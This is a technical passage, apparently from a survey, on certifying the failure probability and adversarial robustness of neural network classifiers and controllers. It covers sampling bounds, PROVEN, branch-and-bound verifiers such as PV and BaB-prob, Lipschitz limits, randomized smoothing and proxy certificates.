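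The method can't do the same for very low tolerances. A successful trial can multiply the score of a failure rate ε by at most 1/(1 − ε), whatever the simulators predict. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.001 at δ = 10^-5 therefore takes at least 11,508 real trials, the same number the zero-failure test needs.

### A finite list of possible distributions

Sometimes the tester can list the possible conditions, such as dry weather, rain and fog, without knowing which will occur. Anderson and Sojoudi treat this case in an appendix. For q possible distributions, they solve a separate scenario problem for each one, with fresh samples and an error allowance of δ/q. Each problem needs

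N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(q/δ) + d)

samples, where d is again the number of adjustable variables. The final output region is the union of the q regions, because the output may lie in a different place under each distribution. The certified margin is the lowest of the q margins.

With ten distributions, ε = 0.001, δ = 10^-5 and one variable, their formula gives 29,632 samples per distribution. The exact bound requires 13,809 per distribution, or about 138,000 in total.

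A tester who needs only the margin doesn't have to divide δ. The reported number is too high only if it exceeds the true level for the worst distribution on the list. Because it is the lowest of the ten results, this can happen only if the test of that distribution gave too high a result, which has a probability of at most δ. Ten samples of 11,508 are therefore enough. The tester still has to divide δ for the output region if the real noise can change from one listed distribution to another, because the region could then be wrong for any of them.

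A certificate for every noise distribution on the list also covers mixtures of them. If 70% of frames come from dry weather and 30% from rain, the overall failure probability is a weighted average of two probabilities that are each at most ε, so it is also at most ε. But the certificate doesn't cover rain and fog in the same frame, or noise with a strength between two listed values, because these are new distributions.

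GS and colleagues use a list of this kind for their simulated car, with nine combinations of mass and friction. When they reduced the mass by a quarter, the upper bound on one policy's failure rate was 20.9% with normal friction and 20.3% with friction also reduced by a quarter. Either bound alone would be too high to certify the policy for the whole list at their 5% limit.

### Consecutive frames

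Noise recorded from a real sensor may be correlated over time, and Anderson and Sojoudi warn that this invalidates their guarantee.

Suppose the noise in a video stays the same from frame to frame and changes to a fresh draw once every 30 frames on average, or once a second. A network with failure probability p then gets through N frames without a failure with probability

(1 − p) · (1 − p/30)^(N − 1).

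For p = 0.001 and N = 11,508, the network has a 68% chance of passing, but the tester would believe the chance was at most 0.001%. Reducing the actual chance to 0.001% takes about 345,000 frames, or 3.2 hours of video instead of 6.4 minutes.

As with episodes in reinforcement learning, the tester can treat each recording as one sample and count it as failed if any of its frames fails. The failure probability of a frame at any fixed position can't exceed that of the whole recording, so the tester can certify both with 11,508 independent recordings if none fails. This also reduces the number of samples needed. For a quadcopter run with 1,200 predicted values and a coverage of 99.99%, Hashemi and colleagues used 20,000 calibration runs. Their earlier method, which divided ε among the values, would have needed at least 24 million.

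A clear correlation between the margins of neighbouring frames shows that the frames are dependent, but this check can miss dependence because rare failures can cluster even when ordinary margins aren't correlated. Testers therefore have to justify independence by how the recordings were made, for example on different days with different cameras.

Dependence between frames also matters after a valid test. If p = 0.001 and frames are independent, ten consecutive frames all fail with probability 10^-30. With the slowly changing noise above, the probability is about 0.0007, so a vehicle that waits for ten frames to agree before braking would gain almost no protection.

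### Changes to the network after the test

If an updated network gives a different label from the old one on at most a fraction κ of noisy inputs, its failure probability is at most ε + κ. A tester with access to both versions can bound κ by counting disagreements. This takes as many queries to the new network as a fresh test, but it doesn't require correct labels, which can save a lot of work when the test covers thousands of road scenes.

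For a controller, a different score can make a certificate less dependent on the network. Huang and colleagues calibrated regions for a simulated linear system with a target coverage of 95%, then changed the starting states and the controller but not the noise. With both changed, two regions calibrated directly on the system's states contained only 66.7% and 11.3% of runs, while a region calibrated on prediction errors contained nearly all of them. The predictions already account for the new controller's commands, so the errors consist mostly of noise, which hasn't changed. This region had almost six times the volume of the other two. A formal guarantee for the new controller also requires a limit on the fitted model's error, and Huang and colleagues leave the problem of finding that limit from data to future work.

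A supplier may also change the network without telling anyone. The tester can check for this by keeping the original noisy images and outputs and resubmitting some of the images later. If the network is supposed to be deterministic, any different output is evidence of a change. Scores are better than labels here because almost any change to the weights alters the scores slightly. With labels alone, resubmitting all 11,508 images has a 99.999% chance of detecting a change that alters the label of at least one input in a thousand.

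A server that stores earlier queries can defeat this check by returning the old answers. It could also recognize the original test, since no vehicle sends thousands of noisy copies of one photograph, and answer it with a more reliable network. The tester can make this harder by spreading the queries out and mixing them with ordinary traffic, or by testing a sealed copy of the software that runs in the vehicle. But queries alone can't prove that a network behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, so every black-box certificate has to assume that it does.

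## Computing the failure probability from the weights: PROVEN and branch and bound

Every certificate described so far relies on random queries, so it has an error allowance δ and needs many queries at low tolerances. An analyst who has the weights can avoid both problems with symbolic verification, which calculates lower and upper bounds on the failure probability p without relying on random samples. The method needs a formula for the noise distribution, and its computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

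### A network with two inputs

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the noise is uniform over the square in which both lie between −1 and 1. The margin is

1.9 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

The network fails only if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1.9, which happens in a triangle at the corner (1, 1). The triangle has an area of 0.005 and the square has an area of 4, so p is exactly 0.00125.

This network meets a tolerance of 0.002, but a black-box tester would struggle to show it. At δ = 10^-5, the zero-failure test takes 5,751 samples. On average about seven of them will fail, so the network passes only about once in 1,300 attempts. A Clopper–Pearson test can certify the network, but it needs roughly 90,000 samples for a 90% chance of doing so.

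An analyst with the weights can start with interval arithmetic, which carries the range of each input through the network one operation at a time. Each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, so the margin lies between −0.1 and 1.9. Because this range includes negative numbers, it doesn't show whether the margin can actually be negative.

Splitting both inputs at zero gives four equal squares. In three of them at least one ReLU outputs zero, so the margin is at least 0.9 and three quarters of the noise is provably safe. In the fourth square both inputs are positive and the ReLUs leave them unchanged, so the margin is 1.9 − x₁ − x₂. The failing inputs form a triangle, and the analyst can calculate its area. This proves that p = 0.00125 without random sampling.

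### PROVEN: one affine bound for all the noise

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds the failure probability without splitting anything. It encloses the margin between two affine functions of the inputs and calculates the probability that each function is negative.

The affine functions come from programs for worst-case verification, such as CROWN. For noise that changes each input by at most r, CROWN first calculates the range of inputs each ReLU can receive. If that range includes both negative and positive values, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. It then works backward through the layers and combines the lines into one affine function that is never above the margin and another that is never below it.

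In the two-input example, ReLU(x) is at least x and at most (x + 1)/2 when x is between −1 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.9 − x₁/2 − x₂/2 and at most 1.9 − x₁ − x₂. The first function is negative with probability 0.005 and the second with probability 0.00125, so p is between 0.00125 and 0.005. The upper bound on p is four times the true value and too high to certify a tolerance of 0.002.

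Calculating the exact distribution of a weighted sum is difficult when there are hundreds of inputs. If the noise on each input is independent, symmetric and at most r, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality instead:

p ≤ exp(−m² / (2r² · Σ a_i²)).

Here m, which must be positive, is the value of the lower affine function at the clean input, and the a_i are its weights on the inputs. The formula is crude for two inputs, where it gives a bound of 0.44 instead of 0.005, but it works much better for images. A worst-case analysis assumes that every pixel changes in the most harmful direction, which lowers the affine function by r · Σ|a_i|. Random changes mostly cancel, so if all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have equal weight, the amount to subtract from m at a tolerance of 0.0001 is about 6.5 times smaller than in the worst case.

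The next table gives the largest noise radius that Weng and colleagues could certify for several networks, averaged over ten images each. They call 1 − ε the "confidence", but ε, here 0.01%, is the failure probability they tolerate, and the certificates have no sampling error.

| Network | Worst case | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05756 | 0.05818 |
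| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 0.03583 | 0.03601 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01293 | 0.01295 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 | 0.00265 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 0.00210 |

Accepting one failure in ten thousand raises the certified radius by 76% for the first network but only 11% for the last. Accepting failures in 95% of cases adds almost nothing more. The affine functions are therefore the limiting factor. They have to hold for all noise within the radius, so they get further from the true margin as the radius grows, and this happens quickly in deep networks. If pixel values span a range of one, the certified CIFAR-10 radii are smaller than one grey level.

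PROVEN's Gaussian version is only approximate, because the affine functions hold only within a limited radius and Gaussian noise is unbounded. Weng and colleagues keep the standard deviation of each pixel to at most a third of the radius, so that any single pixel's noise stays inside the radius with a probability of at least 99.7%. But if all 784 pixels of an MNIST image vary independently at the largest allowed standard deviation, 88% of noisy images have at least one pixel outside the radius. For a strict certificate, the analyst has to add the probability of leaving the radius to the failure probability. Keeping this addition below 0.0001 requires a radius of about 5.3 standard deviations.

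### Splitting the inputs

Branch and bound improves loose bounds by dividing the problem into parts and bounding each part separately. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, divide the input space into boxes. Their program, PV, works as follows:

1. Start with one box that contains every possible noisy input.
2. Select the boxes with the highest probability and bound the margin in each, using a method such as CROWN.
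3. If a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, set it aside and add its probability to the safe or unsafe total.
4. Cut each undecided box in two and return to step 2.

At every stage, p is at least the unsafe total and at most one minus the safe total. PV stops when these bounds show whether the network meets the tolerance.

In the two-input example, suppose the analyst uses interval arithmetic and cuts every undecided square into four in each round, starting with the split at zero. After four rounds, the only undecided square has both inputs between 0.875 and 1 and contains 0.39% of the noise. After seven rounds and 60 squares, p lies between 0.00092 and 0.00171, which certifies the tolerance of 0.002 because the upper bound is below it.

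The bounds would never meet, because squares can't fit exactly against the diagonal edge of the failing triangle. Each further round halves the width of the undecided strip and roughly doubles the number of squares in it. With n inputs, halving the width multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(n−1), which is 16 for five inputs and a 236-digit number for an MNIST image.

PV needs a formula for the probability of any box, so a camera simulator that only produces images is not enough. Such a formula is usually available when the noise on each input is independent, and also for mixtures of such distributions. For correlated Gaussian noise, Boetius and colleagues add a layer in front of the network that turns independent Gaussian numbers into correlated ones. PV can also handle noise with no upper limit by splitting the range at ever larger values until the remaining outer boxes have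 a negligible probability.

Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound, meaning its bounds are always correct if the method for bounding the margin is correct. The proof does not account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which a certificate for a real product would have to cover. They also prove that PV is complete, meaning it always reaches an answer in finite time, given suitable rules for selecting and splitting boxes. The completeness proof assumes that a margin of exactly zero has probability zero. It also assumes that the failure probability does not exactly equal the tolerance, because the bounds could otherwise approach that value forever without settling the question.

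Finite time can still be impractically long. The problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. No known method solves every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

PV is fast on networks with few inputs. On a set of robustness questions about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program called SpaceScanner. Exact Count timed out on ACAS Xu networks in RoMA's evaluation, but its task was harder. It had to calculate the failure rate exactly, while PV stops as soon as its bounds are tight enough to answer the question.

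The same method can compare several probabilities. Boetius and colleagues use it to check whether a network that makes hiring or credit decisions approves disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones. PV bounds each approval rate separately and then bounds their ratio. It took less than a minute to solve problems that FairSquare, an earlier program for such questions, couldn't solve in 15 minutes.

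### Splitting the units

An image has too many inputs to split, so Wang and Tsiotras's program, BaB-prob, splits the network's ReLUs instead. Many of them may behave the same way for all the noise under test, and those don't need splitting. BaB-prob picks a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative and creates one branch where that input is negative and another where it isn't. The ReLU outputs zero in the first branch and leaves its input unchanged in the second, so neither branch needs the loose enclosing lines for that ReLU.

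In the two-input example, BaB-prob would start with PROVEN's upper bound of 0.005. Splitting the first ReLU proves one branch safe and reduces the bound to 0.0025. Splitting the second reduces it to 0.00125, the exact value. These two splits give a tighter bound than the 60 squares because the program can calculate directly with the slanted edge of the failing triangle inside each branch.

For each branch, BaB-prob computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that an input belongs to the branch and is safe. It adds these bounds over all branches to bound the total probability that an input is safe, then splits the branch with the widest gap between its two bounds. Once a branch has no ReLUs left to split, the network is affine in that branch and the two bounds are equal. Since the number of ReLUs is finite, BaB-prob eventually reaches an answer. Wang and Tsiotras prove this for ReLU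 networks and state that the proof extends to other piecewise-linear activation functions. In the worst case, k undecided ReLUs require 2^k branches.

The order of the splits matters a great deal. Deep in the network, the number that reaches a ReLU is a complicated function of the input, and BaB-prob has only affine bounds on it. It therefore can't assign some inputs to a branch, which widens the gap. One strategy avoids this by splitting the ReLUs layer by layer from the front. The other estimates which splits would improve the margin bound most and skips those that leave too many inputs unassigned.

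Wang and Tsiotras compared both strategies with PV and their own version of PROVEN. They used a tolerance of 5%, one randomly chosen wrong class per image, and a time limit of 120 seconds. The table shows how often each method reached an answer and its average time, including unsuccessful runs.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, layer by layer | BaB-prob, by estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
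| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 units | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% (0.25 s) | 100% (0.25 s) |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% (65 s) | 20% (103 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional, 2 layers of 64 channels | 784 | 37% | 0% | 47% (70 s) | 57% (62 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% (7 s) | 83% (23 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% (108 s) | 33% (85 s) |
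| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% (15 s) | 48% (64 s) | 48% (66 s) |

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image and can have tens of thousands of units in one layer. Choosing splits by estimated gain sometimes took a hundredth as many splits on these networks. PV remained far better on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs to divide.

The image tests used very weak Gaussian noise, with 99.7% of it within a distance of 0.02 from the clean MNIST image. Over 784 pixels, this is a standard deviation of about 0.0007 per pixel, or a sixth of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

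The reported answers also have a sampling error, although the method in principle has none. The probabilities of PV's boxes are easy to calculate, but BaB-prob's branches have slanted edges, and calculating their probabilities can take a long time with hundreds of inputs. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated each branch's probability from 100,000 random samples. They report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the answers. The real confidence may be lower, because their calculation uses estimated probabilities instead of the true ones, and the program checks the confidence repeatedly and stops once it is high enough.

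At the same tolerance and an error allowance of 10^-4, the zero-failure test takes 180 queries to the network. For a network that almost never fails, the test would give a comparable certificate in a fraction of a second, without the weights. BaB-prob as tested is more useful when the failure probability is near the tolerance, and it can also establish that the probability exceeds the tolerance.

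On 60 very small networks, Wang and Tsiotras checked the answers against a sampling estimate accurate to 0.1 percentage points. PV and both versions of BaB-prob agreed with the estimate every time. PROVEN gave no wrong answers but certified only 9 of the 49 networks that met the tolerance.

### Sampling compared with PROVEN

Anderson and Sojoudi compared PROVEN with the smallest sampled margin on networks that PROVEN's developers had used. Both methods give a lower bound on the margin at tolerance ε, but only the sampling result has an error allowance, which was 10^-5. For the MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units and ε = 0.001, the averages over ten images were:

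| Noise radius | PROVEN | Smallest sampled margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| 0.024 | 44.14 | 35.97 |
| 0.05 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| 0.1 | −729.24 | 31.10 |
| 0.5 | −6,872.3 | 6.89 |

PROVEN stops certifying the network between 0.024 and 0.05, which is consistent with the average limit of about 0.035 that Weng and colleagues found at a lower tolerance. Sampling still certifies it at 0.5 on average. The result is similar for a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 units. Both methods certify it at a radius of 0.0023, but at 0.003 PROVEN's bound falls to −91.20 while the smallest sampled margin is 33.12.

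At a radius of 0.05, raising the tolerance ε from 0.001 to 0.25 only improves PROVEN's bound from −111.09 to −107.39. Working backward from these two bounds with Hoeffding's formula gives an average of about −104 for the affine function at the clean image, so the function is already far below zero before any noise lowers it.

Anderson and Sojoudi suspected that the affine functions were the cause and tested this on 100 random linear classifiers, for which such functions are exact. The two methods nearly agreed on these classifiers. At a radius of 0.1, PROVEN gave 1.40 and sampling gave 1.56, and neither method could certify robustness at a radius of 0.5.

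However, the sizes of the margins in the MNIST comparison are probably not comparable. At a radius of 0.01 and ε = 0.25, PROVEN's average bound is 69.41, so on a typical image most noisy versions should have a margin around 69 or higher. Yet the smallest sampled margin is 37.12 with 101 samples and 36.86 with 25,026. The minimum hardly changes as the sample grows, so nearly all the sampled margins were probably close to 37. The two columns may therefore come from different images, wrong classes or score scales. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy, so this explanation is an inference from the numbers. It is safer to compare which certificates each method issued, and sampling clearly reached larger radii.

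### Combining weights and samples

Anderson and Sojoudi also propose a hybrid that reduces the computation needed for each sample but not the number of samples. It keeps the first few layers of the network and replaces the rest with affine bounds, chosen so that the new margin is never higher than the original. The tester then runs the noisy inputs through this shallower surrogate network and takes the smallest margin. Any certificate for the surrogate also holds for the original network.

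The hybrid was tested on networks with random weights, 3 to 25 layers and 250 units per hidden layer, using 1,000 samples each. Keeping only a small fixed number of layers cut the sampling time by a factor of nearly 100, and keeping a number proportional to the square root of the depth cut it by a factor of almost 10. The certified margin averaged 0.1 without the hybrid and fell only slightly with it.

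Trained networks may not behave so well. The affine bounds in the MNIST comparison became useless at a radius of 0.05, and the hybrid relies on the same kind of bound for its later layers. The hybrid also needs the weights, and usually a limit on the size of the noise. Large networks would benefit most from queries that take less compute, but affine bounds are usually loosest for them.

An analyst can instead use the weights to reduce the number of samples. In the two-input example, four rounds of splitting leave one undecided square that contains 0.39% of the noise. To certify a tolerance of 0.002 overall, the analyst only has to show that at most 51.2% of the inputs in that square fail. The true share is 32%. About 200 samples from the square give a 90% chance of certifying this at δ = 10^-5, whereas sampling from the whole noise distribution would take roughly 90,000. This works because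 uniform noise is easy to sample within a box and splitting has already located nearly all the safe inputs. For images, splitting the inputs rarely leaves so little of the noise undecided.

### Access, size and tolerance

A buyer who can only query a supplier's server has to use sampling. The supplier could run PV and publish the result, but the buyer would need evidence that the server runs the network PV analysed.

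When the weights are available and the network has few inputs, as many controllers do, PV usually gives the stronger certificate. It has no error allowance, can certify tolerances far below what sampling can reach, and can decide cases where the failure probability is close to the tolerance without a huge sample. It can also prove that the failure probability exceeds the tolerance.

For image classifiers, PROVEN gives a better result than sampling when the noise is weak and the tolerance is very low. In the MNIST comparison, both methods took about two seconds per image at a tolerance of ε = 0.001. PROVEN's time doesn't depend on the tolerance, but at 10^-9 the zero-failure test used for sampling would take about 12 days on the same laptop. A rough extrapolation of Weng and colleagues' results suggests that PROVEN could certify 10^-9 for the three-layer network up to a radius of about 0.034,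 around 40% beyond its worst-case limit. At a radius of 0.1, PROVEN gives no result at any tolerance, while sampling can certify a tolerance of 0.001 in seconds.

Few methods work on very large networks. At a tolerance of 5%, BaB-prob answered only 57% of the questions about an MNIST network with about 10,000 units. Wang and Tsiotras also had to leave out some competition networks that didn't fit in the graphics card's memory or contained unsupported layers. Sampling still works on much larger networks, such as the ImageNet classifiers in PROVERO's tests. But none of these methods can currently certify a classifier of that size to a tolerance of 10^-9 under realistic camera noise.

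## Worst-case inputs: what noise samples miss, and randomized smoothing

Symbolic bounds on a failure probability avoid sampling error, but they still allow rare failures, which an attacker can search for. A buyer who expects attacks needs a worst-case guarantee, which rules out failure on every input in a given set.

### A region that samples never reach

Suppose a tester adds uniform noise to an MNIST digit, changing each of its 784 pixels by at most r. The noisy images fill a cube centred on the clean image. As with the road-sign photograph, the noise almost never stays within half the radius. A cube with the same centre and half the width contains a noisy image with probability 2^-784, or about 10^-236.

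A network could mislabel every image in the smaller cube and still pass, because the chance that any of 11,508 draws lands there is about 10^-232. The certificate would also be true, since the failure probability is far below one in a thousand, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to r/2 would always succeed.

This network also mislabels the clean image, so one extra query, on that image, would reveal the failure. But a failing cube of the same size could instead fill a corner of the large cube. Halving every side divides the large cube into 2^784 cubes of that size, and 11,508 queries can test points in at most 11,508 of them.

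### Two radii for the same networks

Anderson and Sojoudi measured this difference on two MNIST classifiers, with two and three hidden layers of 20 units. They used mixed-integer programming, which needs the weights, to find the exact distance from each clean image to the nearest failing one. Averaged over ten images, an attacker needs to change pixels by at most about 0.07. Yet at ε = 0.001 and a noise radius of 0.1, the smallest sampled margin certifies both networks on average, with bounds of 10.25 and 12.57.

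Both results can be correct because a failing image can exist within 0.1 of the clean one even when fewer than one random image in a thousand fails. Random failures can be far rarer still for a linear classifier. Suppose its margin gives all 784 pixels equal weight and reaches zero when an attacker moves every pixel by 0.07 in the harmful direction. Uniform noise of radius 0.1 makes this classifier fail with probability below 10^-83, by Hoeffding's inequality, because random changes mostly cancel.

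It is likely that at least one image had both a failing neighbour within 0.1 and a certificate at 0.1, but the published averages don't prove it. Anderson and Sojoudi warn that certificates like theirs may fail completely against an attacker.

### Adding a limit on the rate of change

A tester can't infer anything about the inputs between samples without knowing how fast the output can change. A Lipschitz constant L bounds that rate. If the margin changes by at most L times the largest change to any pixel, a query that returns margin m rules out failures at every image whose pixels each differ from the queried image's by less than m/L.

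If the clean image has a margin above L·r, this one query proves the whole cube safe. If all the margins are even slightly below L·r, each query covers a cube narrower than the noise cube, so it can contain at most one of the noise cube's corners. The noise cube has 2^784 corners, so the tester needs at least that many queries.

Choosing the queries more cleverly doesn't help. If every query returns m and some corner remains uncovered, another network with the same constant L could return the same values and fail at that corner. Covering the cube is practical when there are few inputs. For a controller with five inputs, 100,000 queries are enough if each covers a tenth of the cube's width.

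*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) studies the general problem of finding the optimum of a Lipschitz function from queries and certifying the error. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) considers a tester who sees only labels but knows which family of classifiers the network belongs to. For example, if the tester knows that the classifier splits a line at a single point, they can check whether the label changes inside an interval by querying its two ends.

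Ashtiani and colleagues show that for some other simple families, no fixed number of queries is always enough. One example is the family of straight boundaries in the plane, when the allowed changes form a disc. The closer the boundary comes to touching the disc, the more queries it takes to tell whether it cuts off a sliver of the disc. They find that a more tolerant definition of certification helps with some families but not all.

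Queries can't establish L either, because the output may change steeply between the queried inputs. A supplier can build the limit into the network, as *LipNeXt* (2026) does for image classifiers with over a billion weights, but the buyer needs the weights to check the supplier's figure and otherwise has to trust it.

### Certifying a majority vote

Randomized smoothing lets a buyer create the missing limit without the weights. The buyer adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and replaces the network's original answer with the label it returns most often. The method began with PixelDP, the noisy network that PROVERO's developers tested. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible radius for it.

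The noise must be independent across pixels, with the same standard deviation σ for each. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives a noisy image the label A. If p_A exceeds one half, no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p_A of a normal distribution lies. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 can turn one value from its minimum to its maximum, or alter a thousand values by 8 grey levels each.

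The proof considers an attacker who moves the image by a distance d. The cloud of noisy images moves by the same distance but still overlaps the old cloud. Of all the classifiers that give label A to a share p_A of the old cloud, one gives it to the smallest share of the new cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about optimal statistical tests, this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move, at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image. It gives label A to a share

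Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

of the new cloud. This share stays above one half as long as d is less than R, so A still wins. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. After a move of length 0.5, A still gets at least 90.8% of the votes.

Averaging over noise limits how fast the vote share can change, whatever the network does, so no covering is necessary. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. One estimate at one image is therefore enough, as with a network whose margin exceeds L·r. They also prove that the radius can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different result.

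### From votes to a radius

Their certification procedure uses only labels:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most frequent label.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute p_A as the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at error allowance δ.
4. If p_A exceeds one half, report the label and the radius. Otherwise report no result.

Suppose all 100,000 votes agree and δ = 0.001. Then p_A = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.999931, and the radius is 3.81σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 votes can give at this δ, even if the network returns the same label for every possible image.

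The calculation is the zero-failure test with a new interpretation. If the road-sign test uses this kind of Gaussian noise, the 11,508 correct labels that certify a tolerance of 0.001 also certify, with the same confidence, that no change shorter than 3.09σ can alter the vote. A larger radius requires a lower tolerance, so the cost rises quickly:

| Certified radius | Unanimous votes needed at δ = 0.001 |
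|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |
| 6σ | 7 billion |

Cohen and colleagues considered using Webb and colleagues' version of multi-level splitting to establish such rare failure rates. They didn't use it because it appears to lack a formal guarantee with a stated confidence.

Certifying a larger radius takes far more samples than raising the confidence, though *LipNeXt* criticizes smoothing for needing many more samples when the tester wants higher confidence. With 100,000 unanimous votes, reducing δ from 0.001 to 10^-10 only shrinks the radius from 3.81σ to 3.50σ.

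### The original network remains unprotected

The guarantee covers only the voting classifier, as *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness as a security measure, also points out. The original network can be vulnerable everywhere the vote is safe. Suppose the network mislabels every image within 3.8σ of a clean MNIST digit and labels all others correctly. Gaussian noise around the digit lands in this region with probability below 10^-500, because noise across 784 pixels has a typical length of 28σ. All 100,000 votes are then correct, and the tester certifies the vote throughout the region where the network alone always fails.

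A supplier who obtains a smoothing certificate but delivers the original network therefore provides no worst-case guarantee. For the guarantee to hold, the buyer has to run the vote on each image, which takes several queries. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns no answer when the vote is too close. With δ = 0.001, this happened for 12% of ImageNet images with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000. Each 100-vote prediction took 0.15 seconds on one graphics card, so a camera recording 30 frames a second would need about five cards.

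An attacker can also exploit these missing answers. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, so that the procedure often returns no label. This doesn't produce a wrong label, but a vehicle still has to do something when its classifier gives no answer.

### The cost in accuracy and queries

A larger σ allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy ImageNet images and tested them on 500 photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the vote gives the correct label and the certified radius is at least the stated value.

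| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without a required radius | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

These radii are small compared with the noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an image with 150,528 values has a typical length of 194, about a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify.

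Better networks have reduced the loss of accuracy. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use a diffusion model to remove noise from each noisy image, then classify the result with a large vision transformer. At σ = 0.5 with 10,000 samples per image, certified accuracy is 59.4% with no required radius, 55.2% at a radius of 0.25, 51.6% at 0.5 and 48.2% at 0.75.

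The number of queries remains a problem. Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 of them takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card. *LipNeXt* reports that most evaluations therefore use at most 1,000 images.

Several newer methods replace some of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrates its predictions once with conformal prediction. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network and reports certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. This kind of approximation normally requires gradients, which a black-box tester doesn't have.

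### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the sampling with what they call a proxy certificate. They run the expensive certificate on a small set of images in advance and use the results to set a threshold on the network's score. The standard version works as follows:

1. Collect 200 to 500 unlabelled images of the kind that the network will receive. Run the full smoothing certificate on each at the chosen radius r.
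2. Add one noise draw to each image and record the network's score for the label that won the vote.
3. Set the threshold so that few images without a certificate score above it.
4. For each new image, take the majority label from 50 noisy copies. Then run the network on one more noisy copy and approve the label if its score exceeds the threshold.

A false approval occurs when an attacker changes the label and the proxy approves it. False approvals are guaranteed to make up, on average, at most a chosen share of all inputs (5% in most of the experiments). The attacker may know the weights and the clean image but not the noise that the proxy will draw.

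An attacker can also raise the score, so the threshold needs a safety allowance. The smoothing formula supplies it. With a 5% limit, the share of uncertified calibration images above the threshold must be at most about

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At σ = 0.5, this is 1.6% for a radius of 0.25 and 0.41% for a radius of 0.5. The next table compares the proxy with ordinary smoothing for a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier.

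| Radius | Approved by smoothing | Approved by proxy | Certified accuracy, smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 47.6% | 28.0% |

In this comparison, smoothing runs the network 2,000 times per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The proxy replaces the 1,950 certification runs with one, so the total falls to 51, about 39 times fewer. The larger figure of 1,950 times fewer counts only the certification runs.

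At a radius of 0.75, the proxy approves no images, while smoothing certifies 45.5%. This is because the permitted share given by the formula falls to 0.083%, and the method can't meet that limit with fewer than about 1,200 calibration images. A version that uses 20,000 noise draws per calibration image avoids this problem. With the vision transformer, it approves 38.9% of images at 0.75, compared with 59.8% for smoothing.

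The proxy can also be used as a first check, with the full certificate run only on the images it rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this takes an average of 829 runs per image and approves 72.4% of images. That is 2.3 percentage points more than smoothing alone, but the full certificate failed on those extra images. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy rejects three quarters of the images and the average rises to 1,512 runs, so checking with the proxy first saves only a quarter of the work.

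The method also works on text. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied it to a classifier of news topics, using noise that randomly deletes tokens. For robustness to the insertion of one token, 70.7% of texts passed the proxy and 89.3% passed the full certificate. For three tokens, the figures were 23.9% and 61.8%.

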